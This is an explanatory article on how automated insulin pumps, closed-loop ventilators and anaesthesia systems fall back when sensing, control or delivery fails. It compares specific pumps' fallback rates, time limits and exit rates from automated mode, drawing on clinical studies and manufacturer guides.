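# Fallback from closed-loop control in insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia systems

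## Why can a closed-loop medical device not simply be switched off?

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment to keep that measurement near a target. Automated insulin pumps do this with glucose, some ventilators with blood oxygen or exhaled carbon dioxide, and some anaesthesia systems with brain activity or exhaled gas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this technology "physiologic closed-loop control", a term that also covers devices that control blood pressure or body temperature. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes steadier dosing and less routine work for staff as benefits of these devices.

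Switching off a closed-loop medical device can harm the patient, whereas most machines are safe when off. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and a patient under anaesthesia may be paralysed and unable to breathe, so treatment has to continue after automatic control stops. The right fallback depends on which part has failed and how long the patient can safely go without treatment.

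### The loop

A person using an automated insulin pump also wears a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes. The pump delivers rapid-acting insulin through a short tube into the same layer of tissue. Software compares the readings with a target and calculates the next dose. According to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*, the MiniMed 780G pump does this every five minutes, giving more insulin when glucose starts to rise and less or none when it starts to fall. SmartGuard is the maker's name for automated mode, in which the controller sets delivery. In manual mode, the pump follows a preset basal rate, the background rate that the user or clinic has programmed, and adds a bolus, a larger single dose, when the user asks for one.

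The FDA calls the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) the sensor, the software the control algorithm and the pump the actuator. The patient completes the loop, because each dose changes the body, the sensor measures the change, and the next dose depends on that measurement. Meals, exercise and other drugs also change the patient's glucose, and the controller has to correct for their effects after they occur.

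An insulin controller works with delays in both glucose measurement and insulin action. A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, not in blood, and the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* notes that its reading lags blood glucose most noticeably after meals and during exercise. Insulin delivered under the skin also acts slowly. Controllers therefore rely on glucose forecasts, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, as the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* describes. When a controller stops, it has nearly always given or withheld insulin in anticipation of glucose levels that have not yet occurred.

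### Three different events called "stopping"

"Switched off" can mean that the sensor signal is lost, that the controller stops while the pump or ventilator keeps working, or that delivery itself stops. These leave the patient in quite different states.

When the sensor signal disappears, the device keeps delivering treatment, but its software has no measurement from which to calculate the next dose. The last dose was probably about right, but it becomes less suitable as the patient's condition changes. A clinician who relied on the same sensor has lost the reading too. The signal can also be much more likely to fail when the patient needs a correction. *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* (Langanky, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 24 very preterm infants. Their ventilator adjusted FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the gas, according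 to SpO2, the blood oxygen saturation that a sensor reads through the skin. The signal was poor for only 1 to 5% of the total time, depending on how the sensor averaged its readings, but it failed in 50 of 76 prolonged drops in oxygen (SpO2 under 80% for at least 30 seconds), for a median of 51 seconds.

If the controller fails instead, the sensor and pump keep working. The patient then gets insulin in open loop, at a set rate with no automatic adjustment, and anyone can still read the glucose on the display and act on it. But what the controller did over the past few hours still affects the patient. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) pooled two home trials with 40 participants. Two adults had severe low glucose during the closed-loop period. In both cases the controller had forecast a low and suspended insulin,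 then lost its wireless link to the pump an hour before the episode. The lost link was probably not the main cause, because one participant had been unusually active that day and the other had apparently delivered too much insulin by accident while changing the infusion set. Still, insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and neither suspension nor disconnection removes it.

In the trials, the automatic controller delivered 17% more insulin overnight than the participants' usual pump treatment. Going back to the usual programmed rate therefore changes the dose, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

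A blocked tube, an empty reservoir or a broken pump stops delivery, but the controller may go on calculating doses that never reach the patient. FDA lists a mismatch between the dose the algorithm sets and the dose the actuator delivers among the hazards that manufacturers should analyse. MyWay Digital Health advises pump users with high ketones, the acids that build up when the body is short of insulin, to leave automated mode, which switches off the controller. They should then inject insulin, replace the tubing and the insulin, and restart the pump without restarting the controller. The same page warns, in capitals, never to suspend or stop the pump. Stopping it would deepen the insulin shortage.

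A fallback mode is the state that a closed-loop device enters when it stops automatic control because it has detected a fault. FDA takes this definition from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for these controllers. The device must detect the fault to enter this mode, so a pump whose tube has blocked without triggering any check stays in automated mode while delivering nothing.

### How long the patient can wait

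Stopping an insulin pump leaves more time to respond than stopping a ventilator or anaesthesia system, but less than a person on injections would have, because pumps carry no long-acting insulin to act as a reserve. UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center's *Ketones and Insulin Pumps* advises users to check glucose and ketones once basal delivery has stopped for more than an hour. Serious trouble comes later. Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia*, collected eight studies in which researchers suspended people's pumps to imitate a blockage. Glucose rose by an average of 37 mg/dL an hour (the usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL). In their simulation of 100 virtual adults, glucose took from 4.75 hours at the fast end to 9.25 hours at the slow end to reach 300 mg/dL. People whose glucose is already high have less time. At the average rate, someone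 at 250 mg/dL reaches 300 in about 80 minutes.

Ventilation is different because the body stores very little oxygen. *Airway management in critically ill patients* (Russotto and Sorbello, 2025) gives the volume of gas left in healthy lungs after a normal breath out as 30 to 35 ml per kilogram, and the oxygen use of a paralysed healthy person as about 230 ml a minute. At those figures, a 70 kg adult whose lungs are full of pure oxygen has enough for nine or ten minutes. This is close to the upper figure that LITFL, a medical education site, gives in *Apnoeic oxygenation* for the time before oxygen saturation falls to 88–90%. After breathing room air, the same person reaches that level in about one minute, and saturation then drops by roughly 30 percentage points every minute.

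Most people on ventilators lack the oxygen reserve of a healthy adult with full lungs. Diseased lungs hold less gas, and fever or sepsis makes the body use oxygen faster. The trial protocol *Pre- and Apnoeic high flow oxygenation for RApid sequence intubation* says that saturation can fall below 70% within seconds in critically ill patients, and estimates that a 127 kg adult would reach 90% in two and a half to three minutes. Children also have smaller reserves, and the review *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* gives a mean of 160 seconds for them. All these times are for the insertion of a breathing tube, which staff prepare for. If a ventilator fails without warning, staff cannot prepare in the same way, though a patient who can still breathe a little has longer.

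An intravenous anaesthetic also wears off over minutes, but more gradually. In *Efficacy of sevoflurane as an adjuvant to propofol-based total intravenous anesthesia*, a trial in eye surgery, the 25 patients who had only intravenous anaesthesia had an estimated propofol concentration of 2.9 µg/ml during the operation and woke when it had fallen by about two thirds, to 1.0 µg/ml. Staff could remove the breathing tube after 6.4 minutes on average. Patients took longer in a trial by Doi and colleagues, cited in *Safety and efficacy of remimazolam for general anesthesia in elderly patients*, opening their eyes at 10.3 minutes. These were planned wake-ups at the end of surgery. If a pump fails mid-operation, the patient starts to wake from whatever depth of anaesthesia the surgery required, while the surgeon is still working, so these figures show roughly how long waking takes but can't be used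 as a safety margin.

| What ends | Point reached | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin from a pump | Glucose of 300 mg/dL | 5.8 hours | Klonoff and colleagues |
| Insulin from a pump | Severe ketones (3.0 mmol/L) | 14.2 hours | Klonoff and colleagues |
| Ventilation, healthy adult given pure oxygen first | Saturation of 88–90% | Up to 8 or 9 minutes | LITFL |
| Ventilation, newborn | Saturation below 90% | As little as 97 seconds | *Personalizing Peri-Intubation Oxygenation in Patients at Risk of Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* |
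| Intravenous propofol | Breathing tube out | 6 to 13 minutes | *Efficacy of sevoflurane as an adjuvant to propofol-based total intravenous anesthesia*; *Safety and efficacy of remimazolam for general anesthesia in elderly patients* |

The first row and the newborn's row differ by a factor of about 200. A pump user whose insulin stops at midnight may sleep for some hours and wake up ill but treatable. If a newborn's ventilator stops, someone who can help must already be in the room.

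### What the device can do instead

A designer has roughly six options for fallback from closed-loop control: hold the last setting, return to a preset rate, move to a cautious limit, switch to a simpler automatic mode, stop delivery, or hand control to a person. Real devices combine these options, and each can be right for one treatment and harmful in another.

Holding the last setting works when the patient's needs change slowly. Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, tested two automatic controllers on patients sedated after heart surgery, using a depth-of-anaesthesia index computed from the brain's electrical activity. When the signal's quality score fell below 50%, the system opened the loop, kept propofol at the most recent target concentration and alerted the nurse, then closed the loop again once the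 signal recovered. Automatic control was active 93% of the time with one controller and 99% with the other, so in cases of about six hours the interruptions totalled roughly 24 and 4 minutes. The same rule could be dangerous in an insulin pump, because the last setting is quite often an extreme, such as zero insulin ahead of an expected low in glucose or a raised rate after dinner. If the pump held the zero all night, ketones would build up, and if it held the raised rate, the user's glucose might fall dangerously low.

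A preset rate avoids this and suits insulin, because the user or clinic chose the basal rate in advance as a reasonable background dose. It can work badly for oxygen in preterm infants. The controller that Langanky and colleagues studied dropped to a backup FiO2 whenever the SpO2 signal failed, and that backup tracked the infant's average over the previous 15 minutes, mostly a time of normal oxygen. So an infant who was receiving extra oxygen during a severe drop in SpO2 lost that extra oxygen. Median SpO2 was 82% both when the signal failed and when it returned, and 90 of 102 gaps ended with the infant still below target. Episodes with a signal gap lasted a median of 135 seconds, against 81 without one, but longer episodes also leave more time for a gap to occur, so the comparison does not prove that the backup level prolonged them. Langanky and colleagues suggest keeping the raised oxygen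 while the infant remains short of it, which amounts to holding the last setting.

Before a device can fall back to a cautious limit, someone has to decide whether giving more or less of the drug is the cautious choice. For insulin, less is safer for the first few hours, because low glucose can become an emergency quickly, whereas even a complete interruption takes most of a working day to produce severe high glucose. An anaesthetic can cause harm in either direction. *A Review of Modern Control Strategies for Clinical Evaluation of Propofol Anesthesia* explains that too little can leave the patient conscious during surgery, and too much can stop breathing and collapse the circulation. A low ceiling on propofol protects a lightly sedated patient who is breathing unaided, but during surgery it risks waking a patient who cannot move to alert staff.

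A simpler automatic mode keeps part of the loop running. FDA describes devices with several algorithms and a supervisory layer that switches between them. An insulin pump could, for instance, drop from full control to a single rule that suspends delivery when low blood glucose is predicted and otherwise leaves the preset rate alone. That rule can only reduce insulin, and for a few hours too little insulin is safer than too much. A ventilator that could lower oxygen but never raise it would not help a patient whose oxygen saturation was falling. A simpler mode also does not help if the sensor is faulty, because it needs the same reading.

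Insulin is almost the only treatment that a device can stop delivering altogether. Automated pumps do this every day for short periods to protect against low glucose. If the suspension continues, the lack of insulin makes the body break down fat for fuel and release ketones, eventually causing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Klonoff and colleagues report that ketones reach moderate levels after 8.0 hours on average, so a suspension that began as a safety measure at bedtime could become an emergency by breakfast. A ventilator that stopped delivery to protect the lungs from excess pressure would cause an emergency within a minute or two.

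The remaining fallback is for a person to take over. In the sedation trial, a nurse could do this when the alarm sounded, and the drug kept flowing in the meantime. At home, that person is usually the patient, who may be asleep. Both adults with severe lows in the overnight trials had a history of hypoglycaemia unawareness, which means they did not reliably feel their glucose falling.

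## What does an insulin pump do when automated delivery stops?

An automated insulin pump that loses its glucose readings nearly always keeps delivering background insulin, so a user who sleeps through the failure still gets some. Some pumps calculate the background rate from the user's past insulin delivery, while others return to the preset basal rate. Pumps also differ in how long they keep to that rate and what they do if nobody responds. The iLet, which has no preset rate, eventually stops delivering insulin.

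### Pumps that calculate a fallback rate

Medtronic's MiniMed 770G switches to a constant insulin rate after more than five minutes without a sensor reading, so one or two missed readings are enough. The pump calculates the rate from its own delivery history, and the user cannot change it. Medtronic calls this state Safe Basal. According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, the pump can stay in it for 90 minutes. After that, it switches to manual mode if the problem persists.

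The 770G can also enter this state while its sensor is working. It does so after the controller has delivered its minimum dose for two and a half hours or its maximum dose for four hours, or when the user enters a fingerstick reading that differs from the sensor's by 35% or more. If four hours at the maximum dose have not lowered glucose, the sensor may be wrong, or insulin may be leaking out around a loose tube. The controller's data cannot distinguish between these explanations but a fingerstick test can, which is probably why the pump requires one before it resumes automatic dosing.

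Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* lists a high-glucose alert among the events that end automated mode on the 770G. A user with high glucose could therefore lose automatic adjustment when they need more insulin.

The newer 780G uses the same kind of rate for up to four hours. That is usually long enough to change a sensor, provided the new one finishes warming up within four hours of the last reading. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* describes the rate as minimising the risk of low glucose while readings are unavailable, so it probably errs towards too little insulin. The 780G also allows longer periods of extreme dosing, with limits of three to six hours at minimum delivery, depending on the reason, and seven hours at maximum delivery. A high-glucose alert no longer appears among the exit conditions in MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*.

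After those four hours the 780G switches to manual mode, where a simpler automatic backup can suspend insulin when glucose is low or approaching low. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System Technical Guide* lists this backup as off by default. It also needs sensor readings, so a user whose pump left automated mode because the sensor failed has no protection from it until a new sensor is running.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin. After 20 minutes without glucose readings, it enters a state Insulet calls Limited. *About Automated Mode*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the user guide, explains that the pump then never gives more than the preset basal rate for that time of day. After an hour an alarm sounds, and the rate stays fixed until readings return. The Limited state has no time limit of its own. ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, confirms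 in a comparison of current pumps that the Omnipod 5 never switches to manual mode by itself.

The Omnipod limits its insulin rate to guard against low glucose. This works less well for someone whose preset rate is too low, because the Pod will stay within that limit all night even if its records indicate that the person needs more insulin.

The Omnipod 5 also raises an alarm when it has paused insulin or delivered the maximum for a long time. In the earlier edition, the user then had to check their glucose, switch to manual mode and stay there for at least five minutes. By the time of the ADCES comparison, the user could restore full automation after a long pause by clearing the alarm.

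Beta Bionics' iLet has no manual mode. Its user enters a body weight but no basal rates, so the pump has no preset rate. When sensor readings stop, it delivers basal doses that it worked out while they were available, and it prompts the user for fingerstick readings. The *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* calls this BG-run mode. The pump gives a correction dose if the user enters a high reading, and if the reading is low it stops all insulin for an hour or until the user enters one that is no longer low. The user can still announce meals and get insulin for them.

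All this depends on someone entering the readings. From the second week of use, the pump prompts for a reading every four hours and stops insulin if the user doesn't enter one within four hours of a prompt, according to Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), a guide for clinicians. During the first week, when the pump has less information about its user's needs, the prompts come hourly and the user has one hour to respond. BG-run mode ends after 72 hours without a sensor, or 48 in the first week, and insulin then stops even if the user keeps entering readings.

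Stopping limits how long the iLet can dose without a measurement, but it also means that losing the sensor can leave the user without insulin from the pump. In the first week, if a missed entry would stop insulin between midnight and 4 a.m., the pump waits until 4 a.m. to stop it, unless the 48 hours have run out. After the first week, insulin can stop at any hour.

### Pumps that return to the preset rate

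Tandem's pumps with Control-IQ, the company's controller, have no intermediate state. After 20 minutes without readings, the pump delivers the preset basal rate, and Control-IQ restarts automatically when readings return. The change is often small because Control-IQ adjusts that same preset rate. Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 user guide shows that in ordinary use the controller leaves the preset rate unchanged while it forecasts glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. However, it limits the rate it maintains to 3 units an hour, so someone with a higher preset rate could receive more insulin after the controller stops.

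Loop and OpenAPS began as open-source projects by people with diabetes and their families. Both control a pump by sending it temporary basal rates that usually expire after 30 minutes. The controller might send "1.6 units an hour for 30 minutes" and replace that command five minutes later. If no new command arrives, the pump's own timer runs out and the pump returns to its preset rate. This works even if the phone or small computer running the controller has lost power, because the controller does not have to detect its own failure or send a final message.

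The pump carries out the last command until it expires, even if that command was zero insulin or a high rate. The half-hour expiry limits how long the pump can deliver too little or too much insulin as a result. The twiist pump, a commercial product that uses the Loop algorithm, follows a similar rule. ADCES reports that after more than 15 minutes without readings, the pump returns to the preset rates within 30 minutes.

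CamAPS FX is a phone app that controls a separate pump over Bluetooth, so airplane mode can trigger this fallback during a flight. In most cases, the algorithm's delivery continues for about 30 minutes before the pump switches to its preset rate, according to Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Travelling with CamAPS FX* (2022). The pump also switches to its preset rate if the sensor fails, and Royal United Hospitals Bath (2025) reassures families that they don't need to remove the pump or go back to insulin pens.

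Sometimes the user has to stop the controller because a working sensor is giving inaccurate readings. The CamAPS FX question-and-answer sheet *Sensor* sets the threshold for switching automated mode off at a difference of more than 54 mg/dL between sensor and fingerstick readings while glucose is steady. Once automated mode is off, the pump delivers insulin at the preset rate.

A preset rate is only useful if it is up to date, but in several systems users would not notice an outdated rate in daily use. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Some Basics on how the Algorithm works* explains that CamAPS FX ignores the pump's preset rates in automated mode but that users must still keep them current. Insulin settings often change during pregnancy, for example, so a rate from before the pregnancy could go unnoticed for months and then take effect when the sensor fails. The Omnipod 5 also ignores changes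 to the preset rates during normal automated delivery, except with a first Pod, when it has no history to work from. Control-IQ and twiist use the preset rates every day, so users are more likely to notice a bad one.

| System | Trigger | Interim dose | Time limit | If nobody acts | Return to automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 770G | No reading for over 5 minutes; 2.5 hours at minimum or 4 at maximum dose; doubtful sensor | Constant rate from delivery history | 90 minutes | Manual mode at preset rate | Fingerstick entry or sensor calibration; five-hour warm-up after a reset |
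| MiniMed 780G | No reading for over 5 minutes; 3–6 hours at minimum or 7 at maximum dose; doubtful sensor | Constant rate from delivery history | 4 hours | Manual mode at preset rate | Working sensor and new fingerstick entry, with no bolus, temporary rate or warm-up running |
| Omnipod 5 | No reading for 20 minutes; insulin paused too long | Calculated rate, never above preset | None | Limited state continues | Automatic when readings return; user clears the alarm after a long pause |
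| Tandem Control-IQ | No reading for 20 minutes | None | None | Manual mode at preset rate | Automatic when readings return |
| twiist (Loop) | No reading for over 15 minutes | Last temporary rate | Up to 30 minutes | Preset rate | Automatic when readings return |
| OpenAPS | No new command from the controller | Last temporary rate | Usually 30 minutes | Preset rate | Automatic when commands resume |
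| CamAPS FX | Lost sensor or phone link | Algorithm's delivery continues | About 30 minutes | Preset rate | Restored readings and link; user restarts it after switching it off |
| iLet | Lost sensor readings | Learned basal doses, plus responses to fingersticks and meals | 4 hours after an unanswered prompt; 72 hours in all (1 and 48 in the first week) | No insulin | Any sensor reading; a fingerstick works only before the 72 or 48 hours end |

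### A sensor that fails at 2 a.m.

In a hypothetical example, a user's sensor fails at 2 a.m. while the controller is delivering 1.6 units an hour, compared with a preset rate of 0.9. One unit of insulin eventually lowers this user's glucose by about 50 mg/dL, which is called their correction factor. Beta Bionics gives a common rule for estimating this factor, 1800 divided by the total daily dose, so this person uses about 36 units a day.

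Suppose that the pump switches to the preset rate immediately and that the user would have needed 1.6 units an hour until 6 a.m.

Shortfall: (1.6 − 0.9) × 4 hours = 2.8 units

Eventual effect: 2.8 × 50 = 140 mg/dL

Someone who was steady at 130 mg/dL would end up at about 270, but probably not by 6 a.m., because insulin acts slowly and its effect fades slowly after delivery stops. At the average rate in Klonoff and colleagues' pump-suspension studies, four hours without insulin delivery would raise glucose by 148 mg/dL, whereas the example's arithmetic gives a rise of 320 mg/dL for a complete stop from 1.6 units an hour. The comparison is rough because the people in those studies had different basal rates, but the gap suggests that much of the rise in the example would come after breakfast.

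The need for 1.6 units an hour is also an assumption. If the controller was correcting a late dinner and would have cut the rate by 3 a.m., the true shortfall would be much smaller.

If both MiniMed pumps calculate a fallback rate of 1.3 units an hour from this user's history, the 780G holds that rate until 6 a.m. and falls short by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, which raises glucose by 60 mg/dL. The 770G holds it until 3:30 a.m. and then drops to 0.9 units an hour. Its shortfall is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.2 units, which raises glucose by 110 mg/dL. The fallback rate is the same in both pumps, so the 50 mg/dL difference comes entirely from the time limit.

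An Omnipod 5 with the same history could not deliver 1.3 U/h, because its Limited state caps delivery at the preset rate of 0.9 U/h. If it kept delivering 1.6 U/h for the 20 minutes before that state began, glucose would eventually rise by about 130 mg/dL.

Staying longer on the calculated rate helps only if that rate is better than the preset one. If the 780G had calculated 0.8 units an hour, the shortfall would be 3.2 units and glucose would rise by 160 mg/dL, slightly worse than switching to the preset rate immediately.

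The preset rate can also deliver too much insulin. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the controller had suspended insulin because it forecast a low, and would have kept it off for another hour. A pump that went straight to the preset rate would deliver 0.9 units in that hour, enough to lower glucose by 45 mg/dL in someone already heading for a low. That person could face an emergency before morning, whereas the user who ends up at 270 mg/dL has more time.

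An iLet would be hard to place on this scale. After the first week of use, it would continue with the doses it had learned for that time of night, which might be close to 1.6. But if the user slept through a prompt and the next four hours, the rate would drop to zero. During the first week, delivery could stop as early as 4 a.m.

### When the insulin itself stops

All the fallback rates above assume that the pump can still deliver insulin. The 780G suspends delivery if it detects a fault in itself. According to Medtronic's technical guide, it does so in any single fault condition, meaning the failure of one component or safety measure, and can infuse at most 0.2 units in that condition. For the user in the example, 0.2 units would lower glucose by 10 mg/dL. The design therefore protects very well against an accidental overdose, but it interrupts insulin delivery.

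Somebody then has to give insulin another way. Medtronic advises users to always carry an emergency kit and to tell a family member or friend where it is. Users should decide on the contents with their clinician, but suggested items include a syringe, insulin with dosing instructions, ketone tests and a spare infusion set (the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the body).

A blocked tube is harder to detect than an internal fault. Medtronic clamped the cannula on 32 pumps in a laboratory and timed the alarm. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the alarm typically took 2 hours 58 minutes to sound, and at most 4 hours 3 minutes. Another set of figures in the same guide gives an average of 3 hours 21 minutes. During a 10-unit bolus at standard speed, the alarm sounded in under two minutes. At 0.025 units an hour, the lowest rate tested, it took more than a week.

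These times vary so much because the alarm depends on how much insulin has failed to arrive. The threshold is around 3 units, so the delay in hours is very roughly 3 divided by the hourly rate. The user in the example would wait a little under two hours at 1.6 units an hour, and more than three hours at 0.9. In both cases they would have missed about 3 units when the alarm sounded, which would eventually raise their glucose by 150 mg/dL. Medtronic warns that boluses under 3 units may not trigger the alarm if no basal insulin is flowing.

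A fixed threshold in units protects small children much less. A child who uses 12 units a day, which is within the 780G's approved range, might take half of that as basal insulin, or 0.25 units an hour. At that rate, a tube that blocked at bedtime would take about 12 hours to set off the alarm, well past the eight hours that moderate ketones take to develop on average. By the 1800 rule, one unit lowers this child's glucose by 150 mg/dL, so the missing 3 units would have lowered it by 450 mg/dL. The sensor's high-glucose alert should sound long before then, and a controller that raises the dose as glucose climbs would reach the alarm threshold sooner. A child in manual mode without a sensor has neither protection.

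Leaks may never set off the alarm, because insulin that escapes onto the skin meets no resistance. Beta Bionics reports infusion-set failures at about 1.3% a day in the iLet's main trial, or roughly one every eleven weeks for each user. The rate was nearly identical in trials of Control-IQ. Among adults, 2.3% of sets failed within 72 hours on both systems. Among children aged 6 to 13, 5.7% failed on the iLet and 5.5% on Control-IQ. These counts include only sets that users removed after glucose had been above 300 mg/dL for at least 90 of the previous 120 minutes, so they omit failures caught earlier.

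Pressure builds up behind a blockage, and when the blockage clears, the 780G releases an average of 1.12 units of insulin at once. That would lower glucose by 56 mg/dL in the example and by far more in the child. This insulin adds to any correction the user has already injected.

### Returning to automated mode

Control-IQ, twiist and the Omnipod 5 return to automatic dosing by themselves after a sensor gap. If the sensor in the example recovered at 3 a.m., these pumps would resume while the user slept. The 780G can do the same after a brief loss of signal. But once its four hours have run out and it has switched to manual mode, someone has to enter a new fingerstick reading before automatic dosing can restart. This gives the user a chance to catch a faulty sensor before the pump relies on it again, but it also keeps a sleeping user in manual mode after the original problem has gone.

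The 780G also requires that no bolus or temporary basal rate is running, and that the pump has finished its initial 48-hour warm-up and any five-hour warm-up in progress.

Any alarm that resets the 770G also switches off automated mode, and the user has to turn it back on before a five-hour warm-up can begin. The warm-up is probably there because the controller has to account for earlier insulin that is still working. Medtronic's 780G controller, for example, subtracts this active insulin when it calculates a dose, and the pump's standard setting counts a bolus as active for four hours. After five hours without automatic dosing, little insulin from before the reset would be left to cause an error.

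The wait can do more harm than the original sensor failure. If a 770G reset at 2 a.m. and the user in the example woke and turned automated mode on immediately, automation would resume at 7 a.m. Five hours at the preset rate would leave them 3.5 units short, enough insulin to lower glucose by 175 mg/dL. If they cleared the alarm half asleep and noticed only at 7 that automated mode was off, automation would resume at noon. They can limit the harm by checking their glucose and taking correction boluses, which manual mode still allows.

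Injections can also delay the return to automated mode. The 780G does not count insulin from a syringe or pen, so Medtronic warns users not to resume automated mode for a period after an injection, the length of which it leaves to their clinician. A user who correctly responds to a blocked tube by injecting insulin may therefore spend several more hours in manual mode. During illness, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Managing Illness on CamAPS FX* (2022) advises restarting automated mode only when ketones have fallen below 0.3 mmol/L.

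The iLet restarts on any sensor reading, even after BG-run mode has expired. By then, the user should have disconnected it and switched to injections, possibly including a long-acting insulin that works for about a day. Beta Bionics is less concerned about overlap with long-acting insulin than with rapid-acting injections. According to its clinician guide, the controller will withhold its own insulin when the user's glucose shows no need for more. This protection is limited because the injected insulin keeps working.

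## How often do insulin pumps leave automated mode, and what does it cost the user?

Users of the MiniMed 670G, the first commercial pump to adjust insulin automatically, left automated mode about four to six times a week. Users of a later model, the 780G, leave it about once a week, and people on current pumps typically spend more than 90% of their time in automated mode. On average, each hour outside automated mode reduces a user's time in the target glucose range by about five minutes. This loss accumulates for people who stop using automation altogether, and a single exit can do far more harm than average if the preset insulin rate is out of date or the infusion set has failed.

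### Exits from the first commercial system

The 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016, still required users to request insulin for meals and calibrate the sensor with three or four fingerstick readings a day. In a series of 58 users aged 7 to 63, people spent 85% of their time in automated mode and left it about 4 times a week on average. Sensor problems accounted for 39% of the exits with a known cause, high glucose for 23%, the user's own decision for 16%, and long spells at the maximum or minimum dose for 13%. Most of these exits were therefore forced, meaning the pump made the change rather than the user.

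New users had more exits from automated mode. Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020), in *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, followed 30 children in Qatar who moved from injections to the 670G pump in ten days. Exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. Exits for a missed calibration fell from 3.3 to 1.3 a week, and exits for high glucose fell from 2.8 to 1.2.

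The children's time in automated mode changed much less, from 85% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing the hours outside automated mode by the number of exits gives an average of about three hours per exit at the start and four by the end. The exits that disappeared were probably short ones, such as those caused by a late calibration that took a minute to fix.

Another trial, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, recorded 5.8 exits a week among 7- to 13-year-olds, who spent a median of 81% of their time in automated mode. In an earlier trial of the same pump, the figure was 76% for adolescents and 88% for adults.

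Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, give the most detailed list of causes for leaving automated mode. Adults used standard insulin aspart for seven weeks and a faster-acting version for another seven, in random order, and the analysis covered 37 of them. Participants had to be willing to stay in automated mode at least 80% of the time. They spent 69% of the time in it with the faster insulin and 68% with the standard one.

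| Reason for leaving automated mode | Faster insulin | Standard insulin | Share of all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 142 | 217 | 30% |
| Too long at maximum dose | 104 | 90 | 16% |
| Too long at minimum dose | 75 | 69 | 12% |
| User switched automated mode off | 85 | 86 | 14% |
| User suspended the pump | 3 | 6 | 1% |
| Unidentified | 159 | 158 | 27% |

The 670G left automated mode when glucose had stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. Like the 770G, it also left after too long at the maximum dose. These two rules, which both apply when the pump is having difficulty lowering glucose, produced 46% of the exits. High-glucose exits were about a third less common with the faster insulin. The equipment was the same in both periods, which suggests that many of these exits followed ordinary meals that the insulin was too slow to cover, rather than a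 broken sensor or a blocked tube.

### People who gave up automation

A count of exits leaves out anyone who permanently stops using automated mode. One observational study followed people for a year after they started the 670G in clinic between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 84 people enrolled, 5 never returned for follow-up, and the other 79, aged 9 to 61, provided data at one or more visits. Of the 68 people with data from the first week, 67 had started automated mode.

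By three months, at least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using it. The number rose to 27 at six months and 28 at nine, then fell to 26 (33%) at twelve. Most of those who stopped did so early, and a couple had apparently started again by the end. If the five people who never returned for follow-up had also stopped, the final figure would be 37%.

Of the 26 people who had stopped using automated mode by twelve months, 16 did so mainly because of sensor problems, which were also a frequent cause of single exits. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sport. People who carried on mostly did so because they wanted more time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

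Other early users reduced their time in automated mode more gradually. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* reports on 71 children who started automated delivery, whose average time in automated mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. The review *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% never turned automation on. It also suggests that clinics could use exits from automated mode in the first one to three months to identify people having difficulties, which fits the timing in the one-year study.

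### Fewer exits on newer pumps

In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues (2022) analysed data that 4,120 users in nine countries had uploaded to Medtronic. Users spent 94% of their time in automated mode and left it 0.9 times a week. The pump initiated 0.4 exits a week and the user 0.5, so most exits were no longer forced.

Medtronic had changed the conditions for exiting automated mode to reduce the burden on users. It had also added automatic correction doses and lower glucose targets, which help prevent the long periods of high glucose that used to trigger exits. The data cannot show how much each change affected the number of exits.

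Users in the main trial of the 780G's controller left automated mode at a similar rate, 1.2 times a week. According to *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, the most common reasons were the user switching automated mode off (0.3 exits a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). High glucose was no longer among the top three. About a quarter of exits happened overnight, or roughly one every three weeks for each user. Adolescents had 1.6 exits a week and adults 1.1.

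The number of exits is a poor guide to the time spent outside automated mode, because rarer exits are not necessarily shorter. If the 94% in Da Silva and colleagues' data covers all hours of the week, users spent about ten hours a week outside automated mode, or eleven hours per exit. A few people who left automation off for days could account for much of that average.

For the Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ, the published figures are mostly for time and not for exits:

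| System | Users | Exits a week | Time in automated mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | 58 users aged 7–63 | 4 | 85% |
| MiniMed 670G | Children aged 7–13 | 5.8 | 81% |
| MiniMed 780G | Trial participants | 1.2 | Over 94% |
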